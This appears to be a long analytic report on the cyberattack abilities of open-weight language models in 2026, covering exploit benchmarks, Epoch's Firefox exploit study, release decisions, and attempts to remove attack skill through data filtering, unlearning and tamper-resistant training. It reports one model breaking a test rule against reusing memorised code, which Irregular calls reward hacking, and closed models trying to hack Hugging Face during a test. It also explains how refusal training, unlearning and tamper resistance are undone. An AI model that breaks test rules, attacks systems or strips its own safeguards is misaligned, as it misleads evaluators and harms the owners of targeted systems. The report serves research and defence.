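The measured lag can also depend on the **token limit**. A model that keeps making progress during a long attempt will score higher with 100 million tokens than with 2.5 million, while one that starts repeating itself will not. If closed models are better at long attempts, a higher limit lengthens the measured lag. AISI checked this for its narrow tasks by running all 96 with 50 million tokens each, and the open-weight models matched the same closed models as before. AISI did not run this check on the range.

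The evaluator's **effort** may matter even more. As with Terminal-Bench, the harness affects the score, and poorly chosen instructions or settings can hide skills the model has. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. Even so, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and about 24% in the joint evaluation two weeks later. The standard error was about one point, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap well, and some detail of the setup had probably changed.

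The difference in skill can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Progress at the frontier is uneven, so just after a jump, a four-month lag can mean a large difference in skill. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in June, but Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score was more than two and a half times as high. That same month, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had closed the gap, so there was little point in debating restrictions on Mythos. CAISI's figures suggest that claim was about two months too early.

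### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. It had tried to limit the model's attack skill by leaving cyber material out of the training. Even so, the company reported that the model scored 81.0% on its internal cyber test, higher than the previous model, according to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody had independently verified the figure at the time.

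No independent test of the released weights seems to have appeared by early November. That leaves some questions open, including whether K3.1 Pro is better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits and how much of the missing skill further training could restore. Moonshot used its own test, so the 81.0% figure can't be compared with a score on ExploitBench or a step count on "The Last Ones".

### Epoch AI's Firefox study

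Most of these tests use old flaws or artificial networks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, published on 30 October 2026, Ament, Edelman, Barry and other researchers at Epoch AI instead used the current version of a browser with about 200 million users.

One study examined the patch gap, which is the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. Firefox is open source, so Mozilla, its developer, publishes changes to the code before the next version is ready. A fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, so until the new version ships, anyone who understands the fix may be able to attack people running the old one. Exploiting this gap used to take considerable time and expertise, or special access to a strong closed model.

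The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours with each of six Firefox versions, released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model had only the information that was public when that version came out. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. The tests ran in a realistic offline environment, so no real users were involved.

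GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. To attack the most recent versions, the model needed a separate flaw that was not public, in addition to published fixes. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

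The same approach failed against Chrome, on which the team also spent about $100,000. This is consistent with Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome but tests only one component. An attacker also has to defeat the further protections that surround that component in the browser. Ament and colleagues don't consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

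The $1,000 figure is a fair estimate of what each further attack costs once somebody has done the preparation. The Firefox work cost over $100,000 in total, including building the test environment and running preliminary trials, and six attacks at $1,000 account for only about $6,000 of that. Ament and colleagues designed the experiment to resemble an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, but such an attacker would not have had a research team to do the preparation. If a criminal group did it and sold the result, its customers would pay something closer to $1,000 per attack.

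The exploit is also only part of an attack. The attacker still has to get people to visit the page, avoid notice, and turn the stolen files into money or access. In a targeted attack, one email with a link might be enough to get the victim to the page, but reaching a large share of Firefox's users would be much harder.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix becomes public at the start of the week and an exploit takes two days to write, the attacker has about five days before the next version comes out, plus however long each user takes to install it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them into releases faster. They do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

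### Lambert's argument that April would have been fine

Some people had expected far worse attacks than a research team breaking into its own copy of Firefox. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Anthropic wrote that if such abilities spread, the fallout "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought attackers would have unknown flaws in nearly all software and the result would be chaos.

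Nathan Lambert collected these warnings in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), a post in his newsletter Interconnects AI. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of skill, its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected security incidents to become more frequent, but he did not expect a sudden change in the kind of harm people faced. He thought opponents of open weights had made a testable prediction, and that it was on course to be wrong.

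On 30 October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert reconsidered. He still largely agreed with his earlier post but said he was "nervous about it" and pointed out that he isn't a security expert. He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive, forced change he expected in how the industry handles software. He thought someone who already expected a difficult period might call that fine, but for everyone else the word understated the change. He gave more credit to the people who had calmly predicted a new era of instability. He noted that the trouble so far had mostly affected companies running large digital services, and that this could change.

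Lambert used the Firefox study to illustrate that harm requires several things to go wrong at once. I think this is true of any one exploit, but it is less reassuring when a model can produce another for $1,000, because attackers who already know how to send convincing emails and sell stolen data only need a working exploit.

The strongest argument against Lambert is that defenders had time to prepare between April and August. Through Project Glasswing, selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, some of the flaws it might have found had presumably been fixed, and many organisations had had months of warning. In June, for instance, the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly urged organisations to prepare. If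 Mythos had been released with open weights in April, attackers would have got it on the same day as defenders. A quiet September after GLM-5.3 therefore doesn't show that an April release would have been equally quiet.

The strength of this objection depends on how many of those 10,000 vulnerabilities were patched, because a machine remains exposed until its owner installs a fix. If most of the flaws were still unpatched in August, the head start made little difference and Lambert's comparison is stronger than the objection suggests. The 10,000 figure also comes from Anthropic, which ran the programme.

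A month is also a short time to judge by. Attackers need to learn what a new model can do and build a harness for it, as the Epoch researchers did at some expense. Intruders often remain in a network for weeks before they steal or encrypt anything, and victims may take even longer to announce it. If evidence of harm emerges later, nobody can withdraw the weights. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models with near-frontier cyber skill, although OpenAI, like Anthropic, competes with the companies that release them.

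Lambert replies that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. In one example from July 2026, OpenAI's closed models tried to hack into Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight them off, The Decoder reports. A closed model provider's filters might block a defender's analysis of malicious code, or the defender might not want to send details of a break-in to another company.

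None of the forecasts included a number, so both sides can claim some support. By the end of October there was no public sign of a disaster, if that meant the failure of power grids, hospitals or the internet itself. The prediction looks considerably more accurate if it meant a severe strain on the people who keep software safe.

### What is known about October

People online began using the label "Black October" in the second half of the month. Lambert describes a run of critical disclosures, including one known as PHP2Shell and another involving GitLab, a service that hosts code repositories. He also cites a sharp rise in recorded vulnerabilities and a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. Another major security incident occurred at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance while he was writing. Cryptocurrency companies had suffered large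 thefts long before language models could write exploits, and Lambert considers the industry a poor indicator of new harm.

A disclosure is an announcement that a flaw exists. It does not mean that anyone has used the flaw, and the person who found it is often trying to get it fixed. A wave of disclosures could come from defenders using restricted closed models or GLM-5.3, from human researchers, or from investigators who found a flaw because someone had already used it in an attack. Researchers usually give a software company time to prepare a fix before publishing, so some of October's disclosures may concern flaws found in the summer or earlier.

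Judging by its timing, the wave could equally be an effect of GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in August, or of Project Glasswing, which had been finding vulnerabilities since April. Lambert sees the wave as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but he doesn't connect any particular disclosure or break-in with a particular model. To separate the two effects, someone would need to know who found each flaw, when, and with what tools.

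Even if defenders found every flaw, the wave would still have helped attackers. Each published fix may give them a clue to a flaw on machines that haven't been updated, and the Firefox study suggests that a downloadable model can sometimes follow such clues within two days. An organisation that used to install ten urgent updates a month and now faces 50 will probably be late with more of them. AI can therefore increase harm in the short term while making software safer in the long term.

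### Whether anyone has traced an attack to open weights

Investigators identified an open-weight model in the 2025 LameHug attack, but the malware used it only for simple commands. No real attack using GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 seems to have been publicly confirmed.

Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. It cites a Google report from May about criminals who were preparing a mass attack with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used AI to develop the exploit. The commentary also cites reports by Anthropic and OpenAI about misuse of their own services, ranging from malware development to investment fraud.

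Those reports exist largely because the companies can see what their customers do. Z.ai cannot see how people use downloaded copies of GLM-5.3, and there is usually no reliable way to tell from an exploit which model helped write it. Documented cases would therefore mostly involve closed models even if criminals had already switched to open ones.

The lack of known cases is still some evidence that open-weight models haven't caused a very large rise in successful attacks, because the extra victims would be visible even without a record of which tools the attackers used. Smaller effects would be easy to miss, such as a modest rise in break-ins, faster work by groups that were already skilled, or espionage that the victims haven't noticed.

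Better evidence could come from a downloaded model and its session logs on a computer that police seize, or from a harness that an intruder left behind. Malware that queries a model, as LameHug did, can also contain the model's name. RUSI wants the British government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to privately run models before criminals use those models routinely.

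## Can attack skill be removed while coding skill stays?

Anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals, so a developer that wants to publish weights but withhold attack skill has to produce weights that lack it. This is easy if the developer accepts a model that programs poorly, but hard if the model still has to be able to repair a company's software.

Some people think a model can't lose its attack skill and keep its coding skill, because finding flaws mostly requires reading code well. Others think the most dangerous part of an attack is building the exploit, which takes specialised data and practice that a developer can leave out of training.

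### Attack skill as a by-product of coding

This Python function sends a visitor a file from one directory:

```
def download(name):
    return open("/srv/files/" + name).read()
```

If the visitor asks for `../../etc/passwd`, each pair of dots moves up one directory, and the function returns the machine's list of user accounts. A programmer reviewing the function and an attacker both have to notice that `name` could hold something the function's author never expected. Training that rewards a model for repairing bugs like this one also gives it practice at finding them.

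Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview supports the by-product view. When the company announced the model in April 2026, its security researchers wrote that they had not explicitly trained it to build exploits. They called the skill "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and said the same improvements made the model better at patching flaws.

Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, but outsiders can't check its account. "Not explicitly" also allows for security material in the training data. Much of the public internet is in that data, including many descriptions of exploits, and ordinary collections of terminal tasks often include some security work. Anthropic published no comparison with a model trained on neither. Its account is good evidence that a developer can produce attack skill without aiming for it, but weaker evidence that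 the skill would appear if the developer removed all the security material.

### Exploits as a separate skill

Epoch AI treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate capabilities, and judges that Mythos Preview's major advance was in exploitation. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploit primitives and combine these into complete attacks. An exploit primitive is a small forbidden ability, such as changing one value in memory that a program should protect.

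Programmers rarely need to build exploit primitives, so public repositories contain far fewer examples of this work than of ordinary bug fixes. To practise it, a model needs an environment that rewards success. If exploit skill depends on these examples and environments, a developer can leave them out of training.

Z.ai's published scores suggest that models that find flaws about equally well can differ a great deal at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws in source code, all eight models in the company's comparison scored between 77.2% and 84.5%. On ExploitBench, the seven models with scores ranged from 24.4% to 78.0%. Kimi K3 was less than five points behind GLM-5.3 on CyberGym but 22 points behind on ExploitBench. However, the CyberGym scores may be close together because the test has become too easy to separate strong models.

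### What Z.ai changed in GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a useful case because it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training. The card lists 753 billion weights for GLM-5.3. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion.

Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. These are some of the company's scores before and after:

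| Test | Skill | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Building exploits | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 of 869 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal work | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal work | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| DeepSWE | Programming | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | Long programming tasks | 19.4% | 42.5% |

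One CyberGym figure is slightly uncertain because EvoLink, a company that sells access to models, says Z.ai's Chinese documentation gives 83.5% instead of 84.5%. Z.ai scored ExploitBench fairly generously, running each task in three revisions and counting the milestones the model reached in any of them. Outside tests support the general finding that GLM-5.3 is much better than its predecessor at building exploits.

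Z.ai aimed its security training at finding flaws, but the score for building exploits rose more. In the model card, Z.ai describes the cyber skill as emergent and says it developed faster than expected as post-training was scaled up. This result shows that post-training alone can supply a large amount of exploit skill, which suggests that a developer could also withhold it. But programming and terminal scores rose sharply in the same training, with the Terminal-Bench 3.0 score growing sixfold, so the better exploits may have come partly from better programming.

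Separating these explanations would have required Z.ai to repeat the training without the cyber tasks and compare the two models. Iozzo discusses an earlier pair, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, which share a base, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*. He found that GLM-5.1 matched Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs and concluded that post-training matters more than a model's architecture, but his comparison also doesn't identify which part of the post-training was responsible.

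GLM-5.3 also shows how much a test at release can miss. Anyone with Z.ai's methods, practice tasks and computers could probably have trained the published GLM-5.2 weights to a similar level, although few organisations have all three.

### Irregular's study of GLM-5.3

In October 2026 Irregular published a study of how well GLM-5.3 attacks networks and how it finds flaws. The firm tested the attacks on CyScenarioBench, its own set of simulated operations based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, coordinate steps that depended on one another, and recover when something failed. Irregular used the officially released weights, and the model refused none of the tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

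GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once. In each, it began with a foothold in an application, reached services inside the network and worked across several machines. It automated remote desktop sessions, and it wrote and repaired the scripts and relays that extracted the target data. Much of this resembles ordinary administration and programming, which is one reason a good terminal agent might do well at it without much training in attacks.

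GLM-5.3's result was the strongest Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In August, Kimi K3 had become the first such model to complete a scenario, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. Closed models were still well ahead. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12, though the tests were separate and not identical. GLM-5.3's result also counts any scenario it completed at least once, so it doesn't show how often the model failed before it succeeded.

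To test flaw-finding, the researchers planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. They then reviewed transcripts of successful runs with help from an AI agent. Code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they reviewed. Sometimes this code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it supported a finding the model had already made.

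Suppose a well-known program checks that a message will fit in the available space before copying it, and the researchers delete that check. A model that remembers the original can compare the two versions and report the missing line without working out what an attacker could do with an overlong message.

Training on public code therefore gives a model both general programming skill and a partial memory of particular programs, including some that run on huge numbers of servers. Filtering out hacking tutorials would leave this memory in place, because it comes from the programs themselves. To remove it, a developer would have to exclude popular open-source projects from the training data, and those projects are also among the best examples of how to program.

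This kind of memory helps an attacker when somebody has added a flaw to a familiar program, or when an unpatched copy still has a flaw that has been fixed in the public version. But if a flaw has been in the program from the start, the remembered copy contains it too, so comparing the copies won't reveal it.

Irregular's planted flaws are therefore a poor measure of how well a model would find unknown flaws in real software. The researchers counted every run where the memory contributed, so the 80% figure may include runs that would have succeeded without it. Planting similar flaws in private code that the model can't have read would give a better estimate.

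Memorisation may also affect scores on other tests that use open-source code. For CyberGym, Z.ai removed the projects' version histories and blocked most websites so that GLM-5.3 couldn't look up the answers. But Irregular points out about its own tests that restricting internet access doesn't remove what a model already knows. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so the problem affects scores across the industry.

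In another test, the researchers forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory. It repeatedly reproduced such code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, in which a model produces the expected result while breaking a rule that the test depends on. For a developer hoping to limit attack skill, telling a model not to use some piece of knowledge is therefore a poor substitute for leaving it out of the weights.

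### Moonshot's experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot ran something close to the missing comparison. It trained one version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with its usual data and another with the cyber material removed. It published the second version's weights in early November.

Moonshot AI found cyber content and vulnerability research in its mid-training text and reinforcement learning tasks, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers use more carefully selected data. Moonshot removed the cyber material from both the text and the tasks and kept general coding material.

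It then tested both versions on xdev-bench-hard, an internal test in which a model finds and exploits software flaws in a controlled environment. The version without the safety measures solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. This table adds the other published scores that help put those figures in context:

| Test | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro, released | K3.1 Pro, no measures | GLM-5.3 |
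|---|---|---|---|---|
| xdev-bench-hard | 33.3% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 57.1% |
| ExploitBench | 32.2% | 74.7% | — | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym | 8.1% | 20.7% | — | 15.0% |

The first row gives Moonshot's own results, reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* and by IT之家 in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The K3 scores in the other two rows come from Z.ai's model card, so the changes from K3 to K3.1 Pro in those rows are approximate.

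The score fell from 90.5% to 81%, a drop of about a tenth, while the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. How much this matters depends on what the attacker is doing. If an operation needs five successes in a row, the chance of completing it falls from 0.905⁵, or 61%, to 0.81⁵, or 35%. But if failures are random and the attacker can try each task twice, the released model succeeds 1 − 0.19², or 96%, of the time, which is higher than the original 90.5% on a single try.

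The cut looks small next to the improvement over K3. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. The full training added 57.2 points, and removing the cyber material took away 9.5 of them, leaving about five-sixths of the improvement. The released model also scored much higher than GLM-5.3 on all three tests, although Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks and Moonshot had tried to remove such tasks from its own model's training.

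Even the 9.5-point difference is uncertain. The published scores of 33.3%, 57.1%, 81.0% and 90.5%, and the 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, all match whole numbers of tasks out of 21. If the test has 21 tasks and Moonshot ran each once, the unfiltered version solved 19 and the released version solved 17. Chance could easily produce a difference of two tasks. The test may have 42 tasks or a higher multiple of 21, or the scores may average several runs, but measuring the effect well would take a much bigger test.

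At least three things could explain why so much skill remained. General coding practice may carry over to exploits, as the by-product view holds. The filter may have missed a lot of relevant material, such as debugging tasks that nobody labelled as security work. Or the skill may have come from K3 itself. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 post-trained with far more computing power. Removing material from the later stages could not remove what K3 had already learned in its original pretraining.

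Moonshot tested removing late practice from a model that already knew a good deal about security, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would build exploits if security material were filtered out of its training data from the beginning.

The released K3.1 Pro is clearly a capable terminal agent. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, according to Moonshot. In Agent Arena, which estimates how models perform in real users' sessions, its score for reliable use of Bash rose from 4.5% below the average model to 7.9% above it, IT之家 reports. But we can't tell whether, or how much, the filter reduced coding skill without coding scores for the unfiltered version, and reports of the launch compare the two versions only on cyber skill.

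The cyber results are also unverified. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, credits Moonshot with a frank account of how it reduced the skill, but notes that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report. Moonshot did not claim to have removed attack skill altogether. Its aim, as quoted in The Indian Express, was to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it reported that the best closed models remained ahead. DeepSeek's open model also scored higher on the internal test, so the filter did little to limit an attacker who could use that model instead.

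It is also unknown how easily someone could restore the missing skill. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence lets users modify and further train the model. The weights are about 5.6 terabytes at standard precision, so training them would need a large cluster. But, as with removing refusals, only one group has to do it. Reward training would also have plenty of successful attempts to reinforce in a model that already solves 81% of the tasks.

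Wallace and colleagues found that security training added little to gpt-oss, but they used a small set of practice challenges and a much weaker model, so their result is only weak evidence that restoring skill is hard. A direct test would be to train the released K3.1 Pro on cyber tasks and record how much data and computing it needed to reach 90.5%.

### Filtering in biology

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that data filtering, safety training and output filters all fail against adversaries who control a model's weights. The strongest evidence against such a broad claim about data filtering comes from biology, where researchers filtered the pretraining data and then tried hard to restore the missing knowledge.

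In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know little about biological threats, and tested this knowledge with questions on related topics. To limit the computation needed for filtering, they first searched every document for words from a long list of specialist terms. They then used a small language model to classify documents with at least two of these terms as dangerous or not. Most documents skipped this slower step, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

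The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, they then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

The likely reason is that the attacker had little to recover. A filtered model has to learn the material for the first time, which takes more data and computing than undoing refusal training in a model that already knows it.

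But the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so a model with a search tool can look up some of what its developer left out. The experiment used small models and ended at 300 million tokens, so it doesn't show what a state with a larger collection could achieve.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model by changing its weights, so that the developer doesn't have to pay for pretraining again. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), by Li, Pan and colleagues, introduced a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security, along with an unlearning method called RMU.

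RMU works on the numbers that a model computes partway through reading a text. It adjusts the weights to reduce

L = ‖h(d) − c·u‖² + α‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

Here d is a dangerous text, r is an ordinary one, h gives the numbers inside the model being changed, and h₀ gives those inside the original. The first term pushes the numbers for dangerous text towards u, a fixed random direction, and c sets how far. The later layers then receive something close to noise and can't make much use of it. The second term keeps the numbers for ordinary text near their original values, and α sets this term's weight.

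On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, RMU lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cyber score from 44.0% to 28.2%. Guessing would give 25%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which are closer to the targeted knowledge, fell noticeably more. A company that wants the model's help securing its servers would lose some of that knowledge.

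The method is also easy to reverse. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous knowledge by training RMU models on ten unrelated examples. Since those examples contained none of the missing facts, the facts must still have been in the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on those.

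The WMDP questions on cyber security test what a model knows, so a model could do badly on them and still break into a server by reading code, trying commands and learning from the results.

### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training tries to make the weights harder to retrain. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated attackers during the training itself. In simplified form, their method looks for weights w that minimise

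L_ordinary(w) + λ · average of L_danger(attack(w))

The function attack(w) gives the weights after a simulated attacker has trained them further. L_danger is low if the model is still bad at dangerous tasks after this training, L_ordinary is low if the model is good at everything else, and λ sets the balance between the two. If a simulated attacker needs 50 training steps to restore some knowledge, the software adjusts the original weights so that the same 50 steps restore less of it, then repeats this with other attacks.

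The researchers reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training, with some loss of general ability. But a real attacker doesn't have to use the attacks the developer simulated. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to an attack's set-up, such as the order of the data, could be enough to defeat this method and another.

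Even tamper resistance that always blocked training in exploits could also block legitimate training in programming. Many people download open weights to train them on their own code. Tamper resistance has to block training that teaches exploits while allowing training that teaches a model to debug a company's network software, and the two may change the weights in similar ways.

### Why biology separates more cleanly

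Filtering training data with a list of terms works fairly well in biology because the most worrying information appears in a limited specialist literature with its own vocabulary. Removing papers about enhancing a dangerous virus hardly affects a model's ability to write a letter or a sorting function. In software, attack material and ordinary code share far more vocabulary. "Payload" often just means the data in a web request, and "injection" also refers to a common way to connect parts of a program. A filter broad enough to catch most attack material would also discard much normal code, while a narrow one would miss bug fixes that show how a flaw works without using the listed terms.

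Dangerous biology also depends heavily on facts found through experiments. A model can't easily work out which change makes a virus spread faster if it has never read the results. Writing an exploit depends more on rules that a programmer needs to know anyway, such as how a program stores data and what the operating system allows. A model that knows those rules and has access to the target's code can try to work out the exploit from them.

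Removing the knowledge is also a bigger loss to users in software than in biology. Most people who use a language model don't need detailed information about biological weapons, but nearly every organisation with a website needs someone who can spot a flaw like the one in the download function.

Advanced exploits, such as attacks on browsers, involve specialised techniques that most programmers never use. Many public explanations of them are in security blogs and conference talks that a filter could recognise. An experiment like *Deep Ignorance* could remove this material from every stage of training, keep ordinary bug fixes, and compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one on ExploitBench and on private coding tests. No published study seems to have done this with a model strong enough to build exploits.

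Even with such a filter, an attacker could teach a model to build exploits without collecting the documents the filter removed. A model that programs well enough to succeed occasionally can generate its own training examples, because the attacker can run each attempt against a vulnerable program in a container and use a script to check whether it worked. Filters for biology mostly avoid this problem, because checking a model's answers about building biological weapons requires a laboratory and a good deal of time.

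## 2026: decisions and rules on releasing the weights

A developer whose model is good at attacking computers can release the weights immediately, release them after a delay, release a version less able to carry out attacks, or offer the model only as a hosted service. Chinese developers did all four in 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June, then held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' ability to carry out attacks before release, and Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

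### What each choice achieves

Publishing the weights immediately gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day. This adds little risk if another open-weight model can already do the same things, but if the model is the first that can, nobody has had time to prepare.

The weights are just as easy to alter after a two-week delay, so the value of the delay depends on what people do in the meantime. They can, for instance, test the model, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. But testing reduces the risk only if the developer is willing to change its plans when the results are bad.

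An attacker who wants the skill missing from a reduced model has to train it back in, which is usually harder than removing refusals. The difficulty depends on how much of the skill is missing, and Moonshot's own test suggests that its filtering removed only a small part of it.

A developer can keep control of a model only by offering hosted access. Anthropic, for example, found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, CBS News reports. A provider can still fail to notice misuse, and competitors can collect a hosted model's answers to train their own models.

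Hosting also lets governments cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in an unpublished letter that it needed an export licence to make Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 available to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, according to Khawam (2026), *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The 1 July release date that ASCII.jp gave for Fable was therefore the date of its return.

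The episode supports both sides of the debate. A government can stop the use of a hosted model very quickly, which nobody could have done with GLM-5.2. But that is also why a foreign hospital or bank might prefer a model that keeps working when relations with Washington are bad. French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar complaint at the G7 summit that month, warning that an American off switch would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it.

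Developers can also combine the options. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) criticises the habit of treating openness as a choice between two extremes. Z.ai first released GLM-5.3 with restricted access and later made the weights public.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it would use the two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls. Axios reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. Z.ai also offered to use a GLM model to scan the repositories of people who maintain open-source software.

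On the same day, the company launched a website for disclosing flaws. The company claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 of critical or high severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use, and others in widely used VMware and Apache software. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights.

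The most durable benefit of the delay came from the flaws people fixed during it. Once a maintainer fixes a flaw and people install the fix, the flaw is gone no matter what anyone does to the weights. The work on safeguards is less durable because a user can remove the refusals from a downloaded model.

Two weeks is a short time for repairs, since security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days before they publish a flaw. A maintainer has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and release it, and then users have to install it. If a small project receives 20 valid reports and its one maintainer needs three days for each, the maintainer will have finished four after two weeks and will need until the end of the second month to finish the other 16.

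The delay probably helped most where one company controls both the software and its updates, as with a website or a cloud service. It would have helped much less with an old server that someone updates twice a year. Publishing a fix can put that server in more danger, as the Firefox study later showed.

The 2,400 figure doesn't show how much the delay achieved. It is Z.ai's own count, it covers GLM models in general, and the company announced it at the start of the two weeks. A more useful figure would be the number of serious flaws fixed on most affected machines by the day the weights came out.

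Z.ai could have waited longer, or until maintainers had fixed a certain share of the serious flaws. A longer wait also has drawbacks, since defenders outside the partner programme go without the model and a competitor may publish a similar one first. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after publication.

### The July letter and the Hugging Face investigation

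In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. An article in Lawfare later reported over 230 supporting companies and organisations besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The companies accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, increase transparency, and let more people find and fix vulnerabilities. They also said that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

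Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. NVIDIA sells the chips that run these models, and Microsoft and Google rent servers to companies that want to use the models. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and one event that month provided good evidence for part of it.

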